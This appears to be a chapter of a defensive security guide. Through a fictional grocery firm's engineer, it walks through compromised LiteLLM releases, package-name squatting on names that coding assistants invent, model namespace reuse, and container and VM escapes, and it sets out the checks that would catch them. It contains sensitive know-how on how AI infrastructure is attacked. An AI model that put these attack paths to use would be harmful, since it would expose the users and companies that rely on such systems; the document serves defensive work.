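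### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) imposes duties mainly on manufacturers of hardware and software for the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products and any severe security incident.

Under the deadlines on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, and within a month for an incident. Reports go through a single website built by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The site was running by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

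The law firm Freshfields explains that an incident counts as severe if it could lead to malicious code in the product or on a user's systems, so a hijacked release like LiteLLM's could count. The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, which would help Owen more than a report to an authority.

Many of the packages on his list have no manufacturer in this sense, because volunteers publish them without a business behind them. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) also describes a reporting duty for open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that support a project over the long term. Stewards have to report only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

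According to the European Commission's page, only manufacturers have to report, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) states that "all entities" must now do so. Running MLflow doesn't make Brackwater a manufacturer, but offering its delivery app to customers in the EU might, so Owen asks a lawyer about the app.

The duty to draw up an SBOM comes later, when the Act applies in general on 11 December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery. Manufacturers will then need a machine-readable SBOM that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies", as quoted by cyberresilienceact.eu. This is less than CISA and its partners recommend. A product could meet the legal minimum with an SBOM that leaves out LiteLLM, if LiteLLM was installed only as a dependency of another package.

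Buyers have no general right to see the SBOM either. The Act's annexes, as Springlex reproduces them, require a manufacturer to tell users where to find it only if the manufacturer has decided to share it. Market surveillance authorities can demand it with a reasoned request. If Owen wants a supplier's SBOM, he should ask for it before Brackwater signs the contract.

### Who could have found LiteLLM within an hour

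Some engineers regard bills of materials as paperwork that nobody uses, and they have a reasonable case. A supplier produces a file because a customer or regulator asked for it, the customer saves it in a folder, and the next release makes it out of date. The EU's rules may encourage this habit, since a manufacturer can meet them with a document that its customers never see. An SBOM would not have stopped the attacks on LiteLLM, because it would have listed the malicious version as accurately as a clean one. Even the G7 group writes that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

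*In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, who argues instead that the biggest obstacle "isn't paperwork, it's visibility", because many companies lack accurate inventories of their own products. McConnell works for Finite State, which has a commercial interest in the new rules, but Owen's search for Starlette supports his argument.

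The March attack on LiteLLM is a fair test of an inventory because many victims, including FutureSearch, had never chosen to use the package. The test is whether a company that heard the warning could use its inventory to find every copy within an hour.

| What the company had | Would it have found an indirect copy? |
|---|---|
| A list of the packages its developers asked for | No, because LiteLLM wasn't on it |
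| SBOMs with top-level dependencies only | No, for the same reason |
| Complete SBOMs from suppliers, saved as separate files | Perhaps, if somebody knew where they were and could search them all |
| Complete SBOMs for every running container, in one searchable place | Yes, in those containers, but not on laptops or in build jobs |
| The same, plus a nightly list from every laptop and notebook server | Only copies installed before the last nightly list |
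| The same, plus a record of every package installation as it happens | Yes, on every machine that keeps the record |

The fifth row is the least obvious. PyPI withdrew the March release within hours, so a company could have installed it in the morning and not found it in the previous night's list. Temporary build machines are even harder to check because they may no longer exist when somebody starts looking, so the company would need a record that is kept after the machine is gone.

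The critics are right about the first three rows, which probably describe many companies. In the last three rows, a current, searchable list still wouldn't have prevented the theft, but it would have told the company which credentials to replace. After the second malicious LiteLLM release, in October, the attacker was trying stolen cloud logins within hours. A company that found its copy of that release in the first hour might have cancelled its logins in time.

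Brackwater has so few machines that Owen could almost search them by hand, but he would have to be at work when the warning came and remember to check the laptops. He sets up a tool that writes a CycloneDX list for each container after every build, adds the laptops and the notebook server to the inventory, and makes each machine log its package installations to a central server. Then he searches the inventory for LiteLLM.

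He expects to find one copy of LiteLLM, on the gateway, but finds a second on Dana's notebook server, installed as a dependency of a package she had added to compare language models. The second copy is a clean version, but that package accepts any later version of LiteLLM, so pip could install whatever is newest when she next rebuilds her environment.

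## Choosing which releases to admit: version locks, waiting periods, signatures and build records

The next time Dana rebuilds her environment, pip will install the newest LiteLLM release, and nobody at Brackwater will have looked at it. Owen would rather choose the release himself. He can't read the code of every release, but he can put several low-effort checks between PyPI and his machines. He tests each check on LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious version from 21 October, which is hard to catch because LiteLLM's own release pipeline built it.

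### Package names that a coding assistant made up

Attackers register names that resemble those of popular packages to catch people who mistype. Coding assistants also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can then register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The researchers then took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, and 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker can therefore ask a model ordinary programming questions and register the invented names it repeats. Current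 models probably invent fewer names than the older ones tested, but more programmers now let an AI agent install packages without reviewing its choices.

For each new package, Owen spends about a minute going to the project's own documentation and following its link to PyPI. He doesn't rely on a package's age, since an attacker can register a name months before anyone asks for it. His check would not have stopped LiteLLM 1.107.0, because that was a release of the real package.

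### A mirror that holds only approved packages

An internal mirror is a server that keeps copies of packages for the company's machines to install. If Owen sets pip to use only the mirror, any attempt to install a package under an unapproved name will fail. This would have stopped the torchtriton attack of 2022, in which pip found the same name in two places and took the public copy. Listing the mirror as an extra source beside PyPI would allow the same kind of attack.

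Many mirrors fetch any package a machine requests and keep a copy. On 21 October, such a mirror would have distributed version 1.107.0 just as PyPI did, and could have continued after PyPI withdrew it. Owen's mirror holds only versions he has added, and he practises deleting one. This gives him another server to maintain. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, which was also serving as a package mirror, so Owen gives his mirror its own row in his inventory.

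### Exact versions and hashes

A lock file lists every package a program needs, including indirect dependencies, with an exact version and a hash for each. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends the pip option that makes hashes compulsory. With that option on, pip stops if any package is missing from the list or doesn't match its hash. Tools such as uv, an alternative to pip, generate the whole file, including the hashes.

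Container images have an equivalent hash, called the digest. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* recommends pinning images by digest and advises against using the movable "latest" label in production.

Anyone who installed from an existing lock file on 21 October got the same clean version as the day before. But a lock file only preserves the version selected when it was last refreshed, so someone who refreshed theirs at noon UTC that day would have recorded the malicious version with a correct hash. Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so Owen sets aside an hour every Monday to review updates.

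### How long to wait

A company that uses a waiting period refuses any release younger than a set number of days, hoping that somebody will identify a malicious release before the wait ends. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned a waiting period for LiteLLM's dependencies. The table shows the earliest date on which a company could have installed each of three malicious releases from 2026 under four different waiting periods, had the release still been available.

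| Release | Available on PyPI (UTC) | No wait | One day | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | 24 March, 10:39 to 13:11 | 24 March | 25 March | 27 March | 31 March |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October, 11:39 to 13:23 | 21 October | 22 October | 24 October | 28 October |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 17 November, 20:35 to before 21:30 | 17 November | 18 November | 20 November | 24 November |

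A one-day wait would have avoided all three. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the March quarantine at 13:38, not 13:11, but a one-day wait covers either time. It would also have been long enough to avoid Trivy's moved tags, which lasted up to 12 hours.

On this evidence, waiting three or seven days adds nothing over a shorter wait, but the evidence is biased towards short waits because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed quickly. The March release might have stayed available much longer if a bug in it hadn't crashed an engineer's machine. In 2024, a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, went unnoticed for 34 days after its first release, so a seven-day wait would not have kept it out.

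Waiting is most dangerous when the new release fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The first attacks on an MLflow flaw in August came within hours of the CVE's assignment. Owen assumes six hours for MLflow 3.15.0, which fixes the webhook flaw. For the LiteLLM database flaw fixed in 1.83.7, attackers took up to 36 hours. The next table shows how long each waiting period would leave a server open to attack if the fix and the announcement came out together.

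| Wait | MLflow 3.15.0, attacks after 6 hours | LiteLLM 1.83.7, attacks after 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| One day | 18 hours | None |
| Three days | 2 days 18 hours | 1 day 12 hours |
| Seven days | 6 days 18 hours | 5 days 12 hours |

LiteLLM released its fix before the advisory, so part of any waiting period would already have passed when the advisory appeared. That used to be a useful head start, but Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that it has gone, because anyone can now ask an AI model to compare a release with the previous one and find the flaw it fixes. They assume that attackers now act on releases without waiting for advisories.

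No single waiting period works for both tables. But almost all the harm from a long wait comes from delayed security fixes, so if Owen handles those separately, a seven-day wait is acceptable for all other releases.

A waiting period applied automatically can also let in a broken release. In July, LiteLLM 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke a cost-saving feature for some Claude Code users, and LiteLLM reports that the affected customers' daily spending doubled or tripled. The fix, 1.91.2, came out on 10 July. A program that picks the newest release at least a week old could have chosen a broken version on 11 July and rejected the fix as too new. Owen therefore reads the notes for later releases before he admits an older one.

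### If everybody waited

A waiting period would work partly because Brackwater would be relying on other people to install new releases first and take the risk. An engineer who had installed the March release discovered the problem with it. If every company had waited a week, the release might have stayed on PyPI undetected for that week.

The March case supports this objection more than the later ones do. Security companies examine new uploads to PyPI without waiting for a victim to complain, and such companies reported the malicious releases of May, October and November. If everyone waited, these companies would have more time to find an attack before it did any damage. A bigger worry is that attackers will adapt by writing code that stays inactive for ten days. Owen needs checks that work even when malicious code shows no suspicious behavior.

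### Looking inside the package

Python packages usually come as wheels, which are zip archives, so Owen can list their contents without running any of their code. Installing from a source archive can run the package author's code, so he refuses packages offered only in that form unless he can build them on an isolated machine.

His malware check combines a commercial scanner with his own rule to stop if a new version adds a startup hook. Of the six malicious Python releases from 2026 described earlier whose method is public, four contained a startup hook (LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, and both versions of agent-framework). The rule would have missed the other two, LiteLLM 1.82.7 and mistralai 2.4.6. A few legitimate packages also use startup hooks, so he will occasionally have to investigate a false alarm.

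Comparing the package with its public source would also have exposed 1.107.0. Singh found that no public commit contained the added folder or the build setting that included it. The release also didn't match its own tag, which pointed to code labelled 1.108.0. Its files most closely matched a commit from almost two hours later, but five of them had been edited.

Four of those five edits were harmless and also appear in clean LiteLLM releases. A program that demanded an exact match would have rejected those releases too, and Owen would soon have started ignoring it. The source archive on PyPI didn't contain the malicious folder, and its only trace of the attack was an extra line in a settings file, so a comparison has to cover the wheels that people install. That is too much work for Owen to do for every package, but he tries it for LiteLLM because the gateway holds so many keys.

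### What a signature proves

A publisher who signs releases has two mathematically linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to hand out. Signing and checking work like this:

1. The publisher calculates the release's hash.
2. The publisher combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
3. The user calculates the hash of the file they received.
4. The user checks the signature against that hash with the public key.

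The signature check fails if anyone has changed a single byte of the file or signed it with a different private key. A valid signature therefore proves that someone able to use the private key signed exactly this file, but not that they were entitled to use the key or that the file is safe.

LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0, but the malicious 1.107.0 would have passed a signature check. The company replaced the signing key two days later and now advises trusting the old one only for images published before 1.107.0.

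Signatures still stop other attacks. Someone who stole the password to an image store but not the signing key could upload an image, but couldn't sign it. The check takes Owen little effort, because a Kubernetes add-on can refuse to start any LiteLLM image without an approved signature. The add-on accepts an image if any listed key or identity matches, so he has to delete retired keys. If he left the pre-October key on the list, 1.107.0 would still pass.

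### Signing without a stored key

Since 15 November, LiteLLM has used keyless signing through Sigstore, an open-source project. There is still a private key, but it exists only briefly:

1. The release job creates a new pair of keys.
2. GitHub gives the job a token that identifies its repository, its workflow (the file of instructions it is following) and its branch.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
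4. The job signs the release, records the signature in Rekor, a public log, and discards the private key.

A user then checks that the signature is valid, that the job signed the file before the certificate expired, and that the certificate names the expected workflow. Together these checks prove which workflow in which repository signed the file, and when. There is no permanent signing key for a thief to copy, and anyone can search the log for signatures that the publisher didn't expect.

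The expected identity for LiteLLM is the release workflow on the main branch of its "project-releaser" repository. The October attacker changed what the pipeline in that repository built, so if LiteLLM had already used keyless signing, the malicious image would presumably have carried the expected identity. Keyless signing is an improvement on a stored key, but it wouldn't have stopped the October attack.

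### Would the repository's name have given it away?

Build provenance is a record of the source and build process behind a release. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a widely used specification for it. A SLSA record includes the release's hash and identifies the system that built it, the instructions that system received and, ideally, the exact source code it used. SLSA's first build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps, so that a malicious step can't forge the record.

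The user has to compare the build record with values chosen in advance. Without that comparison, a valid record shows only that some system built the release from some source.

For 1.107.0, comparing the repository in GitHub's standard provenance with the expected one would have passed the malicious release. That provenance identifies the repository whose workflow ran, and doesn't automatically list code that a later step downloads. LiteLLM runs its release workflow in one repository, "project-releaser", and fetches the product's code from another. The record would therefore have named the genuine "project-releaser". A program would have rejected the lookalike "Berri-AI" repository only if the record had named it.

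A check on the source repository's exact name would therefore have caught 1.107.0 only if the build service had recorded the address the code was downloaded from, in a place the attacker couldn't edit. Even then, the attacker had the owner's token and could have put the malicious code into the real repository. The check would still have been worth having, because that repository is public and anyone watching it could have seen the change.

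Users couldn't count on such a build record anyway. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia listed SLSA provenance among the company's plans after March, and LiteLLM's current guide to verifying images covers only signatures. If a supplier publishes provenance, Owen will need an afternoon to set up the checks and some time to maintain them whenever the supplier moves a repository.

### Testing a release in isolation

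Finally, Owen installs the release on a spare machine with no credentials, blocks outgoing connections and logs every attempted one. This check would probably have caught 1.107.0 most directly. According to Singh, its credential stealer ran whenever Python started and sent what it found to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM should not contact an unfamiliar address while nobody is using it.

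The backdoor in the same release checked for new instructions every hour, so a ten-minute test might show only part of what a malicious package does. Owen leaves ordinary releases running overnight. He may still miss code that waits for a certain date or stays inactive until it finds real cloud credentials. The test takes up a machine and about half an hour of his time, and it also shows him whether the new version works with Brackwater's settings.

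### Models and abandoned account names

A model's name on Hugging Face combines an account name and a repository name. When somebody deletes an account, its name may become available again. A stranger can then register it, create a repository with the old model's name and upload different files. Programs that load the model by name will then fetch the stranger's files.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). The group found models listed under abandoned account names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. It registered such names, uploaded its own models and got code to run on both platforms.

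Pinning a model to a commit, which identifies one exact state of its repository, prevents the switch. A stranger's new repository won't contain that commit, so the download fails. But the pin covers only that repository. In the Transformers flaw of 2026, a model's configuration file could point to a kernel package stored elsewhere, and pinning the model wouldn't have locked the kernel's contents. Owen's admission rule already requires him to copy approved files into Brackwater's own storage, so they won't be affected if someone else later takes over the account.

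The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a signing format for models. The signer lists the hash of every file in the model's folder, including the settings and the tokenizer, and signs the list. Users can check the files against this list to detect any that were changed, missing or replaced. The format works with ordinary keys or Sigstore. A valid signature identifies the signer, as it does for LiteLLM's images, but shows nothing about what the model has learned.

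Few uploaders sign their models, so Owen can't require signatures from outsiders, but he finds them more useful for in-house models. Kubeflow can sign Dana's arrival-time model each night, and the script that fetches the champion can reject any model without that signature. An intruder on the notebook server who found a way to overwrite model files, even through MLflow, could then no longer change the predictions unnoticed. This works only if the signing key stays in the pipeline, where the notebook server can't access it. Someone who can change the pipeline's code could still get a bad model signed, just as LiteLLM's attacker did.

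### Why LiteLLM's repairs after March did not prevent October

Dholakia and Jaff report that after March, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, pinned its GitHub build components and deleted roughly 6,000 old branches of its code. This table lists what LiteLLM says it added in its new pipeline.

| Change after March | Attack it addresses | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Scans and tests run in isolated environments | A malicious tool reads publishing secrets | The attacker stole engineers' tokens through jobs in other repositories |
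| Releases have their own repository | A break-in during testing spreads to releases | The attacker used the owner's token to change that repository |
| Trusted Publishing replaces the PyPI password | A thief uploads from another computer | The genuine pipeline uploaded the malicious version |
| Nobody can reassign a published image's version tag | Somebody replaces an existing release | The attacker published a new version and moved labels such as "latest" |
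| The pipeline signs images | Somebody else publishes a fake image | The pipeline signed the malicious image |

All five changes depend on the people in charge of the pipeline being who they appear to be. In March the attackers uploaded the malicious versions with stolen publishing credentials, which isolated scans and Trusted Publishing would have made harder. In October the attacker had the access of an owner and two engineers, and used the new controls as those people would have. Between the two attacks, Mozilla.ai wrote that Trusted Publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That claim is fair if it refers to the theft of an upload password, but the October attacker didn't need one.

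Pressure to release fixes may have contributed. According to Jensen and colleagues, LiteLLM began sending enterprise customers a private fix for a critical flaw on 6 October. Its engineers had to build and publish every release twice, and for three weeks they spent most of their time adapting fixes to older versions. The malicious release came out in the third week, the same week that, according to Jensen and Wang, the company suspended its office-approval rule to speed up such fixes. Neither account attributes the malicious release to the private fix, and the attacker could have removed the rule anyway.

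After the October attack, LiteLLM removed all but one trusted account from its GitHub organisation and set out to revoke all tokens for its internal systems. Those steps address the cause of the attack. LiteLLM then introduced keyless signing, followed by a permanent private registry where customers can get fixes for the most severe flaws before the public does.

The registry solves a different problem but does not yet serve everyone. Under the trial, the public got the critical fix on 27 October, three weeks after the first customers. The flaw affected only enterprise installations, so this delay did not harm users of the free version. LiteLLM was still considering how to include them. The trial also ran a week longer than planned because the company struggled to make sure that every customer had heard of the fix and installed it. LiteLLM has announced several weeks of further fixes after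 a review by Trail of Bits, a security company, and fixes for the most serious flaws will go to the private registry first.

### Brackwater's two routes

Owen writes one procedure for ordinary releases and a faster one for urgent fixes. The faster procedure skips the seven-day wait and shortens the isolation test, but keeps every other check, because an attacker could disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix. In March the attackers controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive and could have posted a convincing advisory from it. The faster procedure therefore requires confirmation from a source the project's maintainers don't control, such as CISA or the researcher who found the flaw.

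| Step | Ordinary release | Urgent security fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to start | The Monday review | A flaw that somebody could exploit at Brackwater, confirmed by a second source |
| Version | At least seven days old, with no later repair that Brackwater needs | The smallest update that contains the fix |
| While waiting | Nothing | Switch off the affected feature or block access to it |
| Name, hash and contents | Check all three; stop at a new startup hook | The same |
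| Signature and provenance | Compare with the exact expected identity, where the supplier provides them | The same |
| Isolation test | Overnight | Two hours |
| Approval | Owen | Owen and Dana |

Choosing the smallest update matters because less new code means fewer things can go wrong. For the October flaw, LiteLLM published fixed versions of four older release lines, so most customers didn't have to move to a new line.

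Owen tries the rule on past releases. LiteLLM 1.107.0 was an ordinary release, so he would have considered it on 28 October at the earliest, a week after PyPI withdrew it. He would have used the fast route for MLflow 3.15.0, blocking webhooks at the proxy within minutes and installing the update the same afternoon.

Dana's one complaint is that she can't wait a week for each package, because she often tries five or six in a morning and keeps none. Owen agrees that the rule doesn't suit experiments. He offers her a separate notebook server where she can install whatever she likes, provided that the server holds no credentials or customer data.

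## Limiting what a compromised component can reach

Dana's experimental notebook server holds no credentials or customer data, so a malicious package there can steal very little. Owen wants to limit the exposure of Brackwater's other machines as close to that level as he can. His checks on models and releases could miss an attack, so he assumes one has got through and works out, for each component, what an intruder running code there could reach.

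### A login and a role on every service

MLflow now requires a login, and Owen makes sure the other services do too, including those that only programs use. One product can have several entry points with separate login checks. Shriki found that LiteLLM had a separate login check for requests to outside tools. If a token wasn't a valid LiteLLM key, the gateway treated it as a token for another company's service and let the sender in, so any invented token worked. CISA has added this flaw, CVE-2026-59822, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and Wiz saw attackers use it on decoy gateways.

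What an intruder could then do depended on the owner's settings. LiteLLM has an option that makes a tool available to every user, including strangers let in by this flaw. If the owner had shared a database tool this way, a stranger could have queried the database. Limiting each tool to the keys that need it would have left an intruder with much less access.

Owen gives every person and program a role. Dana can submit pipelines but can't change the model server's configuration, and the delivery app can only request predictions. Owen is strictest about who may upload a model for serving. Uploading a model can let a user run code, as editing a pipeline can, and JFrog expects permission to upload to be more common among ordinary users.

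### Separate networks for training and serving

Brackwater's training jobs and model server run in one Kubernetes cluster, where by default any container can connect to any other. Owen divides the cluster in two with network policies, rules that control which containers may connect. The notebooks, Kubeflow and MLflow go on the training side, and KServe and the AI gateway on the serving side. Owen allows only two connections between the sides. A small promotion job copies approved models across, and the notebook server can send requests to the gateway so Dana can compare language models.

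Some Kubernetes installations accept network policies without enforcing them, so Owen tries to reach the gateway from a Kubeflow container and confirms that he can't. He also runs Kubeflow and the gateway on separate machines, because a network policy offers little protection once an intruder controls the machine running the containers.

### Outbound traffic and cloud metadata

The programs hidden in LiteLLM needed an outbound connection to send out the secrets they stole, so Owen now uses a proxy to block outbound connections to any destination not on an approved list. The model server needs to reach only the object store and the address-lookup service, and the gateway needs to reach its database and the model providers. The list contains exact names because LiteLLM 1.107.0 sent secrets to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

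An intruder can still use an allowed service to carry data out. For example, if the notebook server could connect to any storage on Amazon S3, an intruder could copy the delivery records to their own S3 account. Owen therefore lets the server connect only to Brackwater's storage.

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, August 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways, in which intruders collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Limiting outbound connections hinders both, since stolen credentials have to be sent out and a mining program has to contact outside systems to earn anything.

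The cloud metadata service needs its own network rule because it gives temporary credentials to programs on the machine. LiteLLM lets an administrator create a route that forwards requests to any address, and Wiz showed that an intruder could use such a route to steal cloud credentials. LiteLLM's developers don't consider this a vulnerability, so it has no CVE and Shriki reports that they haven't fixed it. Even a fully updated LiteLLM gateway therefore needs a rule that blocks the metadata address. Blocking that address also protects against server-side request forgery (SSRF) in other tools.

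### Credentials with narrow rights and short lives

Blocking the metadata service would also cut off programs that get their own credentials there, so Owen first gives each of them a workload identity. Kubernetes issues each program a short-lived token that identifies it, and the cloud provider exchanges the token for temporary credentials with only that program's rights.

If a thief copies one of these credentials to another computer, it stops working within an hour. LiteLLM's exposed master key, by contrast, still worked after 136 days. But an intruder who stays on the machine can keep requesting new credentials, so a short lifetime helps mainly once the intruder has lost access. Until then, the credential's permissions determine how much harm the intruder can do.

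In an example from Hawkins, an attacker finds Amazon credentials that someone left in a public GitHub account and uses them to stop a SageMaker notebook machine, attach a startup script and restart it. The script then runs with full control of the machine. This attack requires full access to SageMaker, so credentials with narrower rights would have prevented it.

Owen gives separate identities to the programs that read and write models.

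| Identity | What it can read | What it can write |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook server | Registered models and recent delivery extracts | Dana's experiments |
| Training pipeline | Delivery records | New candidate models |
| MLflow | Candidate models and experiments | Candidate models and experiments |
| Promotion job | Candidate models | Approved models |
| Model server | Approved models | Nothing |

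Previously, a script on the serving side fetched the champion model from MLflow's storage. Now, when Owen moves the "champion" alias, the promotion job checks the pipeline's signature and copies the model to separate storage. Only Owen can move the alias, so an intruder in the pipeline couldn't replace the live model without him. They could still produce a bad candidate with a valid signature, and Owen might approve it if its test results looked normal.

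### How KServe and Seldon Core separated models

Read-only storage protects the saved copies of models, but an intruder on a model server may still be able to reach the copies the server is using. Which copies the intruder can reach depends partly on whether the models share a container.

In JFrog's 2024 test, a malicious model on KServe ran in its own container, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to reach other models or datasets. On Seldon Core, all the models shared one container, so the attacker could send the neighbouring models to their own server or alter them to give every user the attacker's answers.

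Brackwater serves an email sorter based on a stranger's model alongside its own arrival-time model. If the two shared a container, code hidden in the email sorter could falsify the arrival times or copy the arrival-time model. Hawkins points out that thieves can study a stolen model to find inputs that fool it, which would matter more to a bank's fraud department than to a grocery company. Thieves may also find passwords in the model's files.

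Seldon Core may have changed since JFrog's test. A team that uses it can check by deploying two harmless models and seeing whether they share a container. If they do, the team should run outside models on a separate installation. Owen repeats this check on KServe after major updates, because sharing a container saves memory and a later version might offer it.

### What a container does not isolate

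A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network on a machine, and can limit its memory and processor time. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to memory and devices. A program that exploits a kernel flaw may therefore be able to escape its container. Krčmář's *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota* describes one such flaw, GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), which also lets an attacker take full control of the machine.

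Attackers exploit kernel flaws. Arghire (2026), in *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*, reports that CISA added three such flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in September. These flaws could let an attacker read or change memory, or crash the machine, but a catalog entry doesn't show that anyone used them to escape from a container.

Containers that use a graphics processor (GPU) have another weak point, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. When such a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the machine hosting it to connect the container to the GPU and its drivers. The helper has full privileges on that machine, so an attacker who can influence the helper may gain control of the machine.

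Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a 2025 flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-23266) with a severity score of 9.0. The helper accepted settings from the container image, so a malicious image could make the helper load the attacker's code. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw, but researchers found other problems in the toolkit before and after this one.

| Flaw | What went wrong | Toolkit version with the fix |
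|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | The toolkit checked a file's location, and the container's contents changed before it used the file | 1.17.4, because the first fix, in 1.16.2, was incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23266 | The helper accepted settings from the container image | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Another gap between checking something and using it | Later than 1.19.0 |

The last row comes from Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), published on 1 July, which also lists every version of NVIDIA's GPU Operator up to 26.3.1 as affected. The GPU Operator installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, so an owner who uses it has to check the versions of both.

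The first two flaws required the attacker to control the container image. Someone who supplied only a model file would have been running code in a container that had already started, so they couldn't have used these flaws directly. Restricting the cluster to approved images would have blocked most attempts. Keeping the server off the internet would not have been enough, because the attack arrives inside the image.

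The danger is greatest when customers share machines. Wiz found cloud providers where the 2024 flaw allowed an attacker to take over a Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) name Replicate and DigitalOcean among the companies that worked with them on fixes. EGI treated the 2025 flaw as an emergency, and its *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) gave the sites in its research-computing federation a week to install the fix, apply a workaround or remove the software.

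### When a virtual machine is worth its cost

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. Another option is a sandboxed runtime such as gVisor, which handles many of a container's requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier of this kind, preferably virtualization, and advises against relying on containers alone.

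gVisor didn't fully protect against the 2024 toolkit flaw. An attacker could still bring files from the host into the sandbox, although on some Linux systems the last step to full control needed changes.

Virtual machines can also fail to isolate what runs inside them, as researchers showed three times in autumn 2026. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) describes a September flaw on ARM processors in KVM, Linux's built-in software for running virtual machines, and its *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes a November flaw on AMD processors. Researchers with a rented virtual machine at DigitalOcean used the AMD flaw to read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory, which can include other customers' data. Both flaws require nested virtualization, a setting that lets a virtual machine run others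 inside it, so an owner can turn that setting off if an update has to wait.

Switching it off wouldn't have helped with the October flaw, which was in the host kernel's networking code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a researcher demonstrated the flaw on Vercel's live service, where each packet leaked about 32 bytes. At that rate, reading one gigabyte would take about 31 million packets. On his own test machines, he also used the flaw to take control of the host.

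In both the October and November cases, an attacker would already need to be running code inside a virtual machine, and nobody has reported a real attack. A virtual machine is still a much stronger barrier than a container, but its host also needs updates.

The overhead of isolation can be small. Firecracker, an open-source system for running small virtual machines, starts one in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 mebibytes of memory per machine, according to the project. These figures exclude the memory used by each machine's own operating system and don't measure how much a model would slow down. Slowdown under gVisor depends on the program, so a team should time its own model before deciding. With GPUs, idle hardware may be a bigger problem, because a card reserved for one virtual machine can't help another that is busy.

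Owen bases his choice on who supplied the code and who else uses the machine.

| Work | Barrier |
|---|---|
| The arrival-time model, built by Dana and stored as JSON | A container on an updated host |
| The email sorter, based on an outside model | Its own rented virtual machine with a GPU |
| The first test of any outside model | A temporary virtual machine with no credentials or outgoing connection |
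| Models from several customers on one server, if Brackwater ever hosted them | One virtual machine for each customer |

### Notebooks

Owen can make the notebook server safer by restricting what it holds and what it can reach, but he can't restrict what Dana runs on it, because she needs to run any code she likes.

He gives himself and Dana separate notebook servers, so someone who gets into one won't find the other person's files. Each server shuts down after two idle hours, which gives an intruder less time to use a forgotten session. He also installs JFrog's XSSGuard extension, which keeps scripts in notebook output away from the rest of the page. Dana checks that her interactive charts still work, because some may rely on the access the extension blocks.

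Next, he removes the long-lived keys. When Dana logs in each morning, the server gets credentials that last an hour and renew while she is working. She deletes the database password from her old notebook, and Owen changes it in case somebody has copied it. Her notebooks now read a copy of the delivery database without customers' names and phone numbers, which she doesn't need to predict delays.

While searching the server's environment variables, Owen finds a model provider key that he missed in his first inventory. Dana had put it there to compare language models. He cancels it and gives her a virtual key for the gateway with a budget of $20 a month.

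Suppose an intruder steals Dana's logged-in browser session for her notebook server. The table compares what they would have obtained when Owen did his first inventory with what they would obtain now.

| Secret or access | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object store | A permanent key that can overwrite every model | A one-hour credential that can read recent delivery extracts and registered models |
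| Delivery database | A permanent password for nearly all records | A one-hour login to a copy without names or phone numbers |
| MLflow | A saved password that can change registered models | A one-day token that can read registered models and change only Dana's experiments |
| Model provider | The provider's real key | A virtual key with a $20 monthly budget |
| Cloud account | Credentials for the machine's role, through the metadata service | Nothing |
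| Outbound connections | Any address on the internet | The package mirror, Brackwater's storage, MLflow, the database copy and the gateway |

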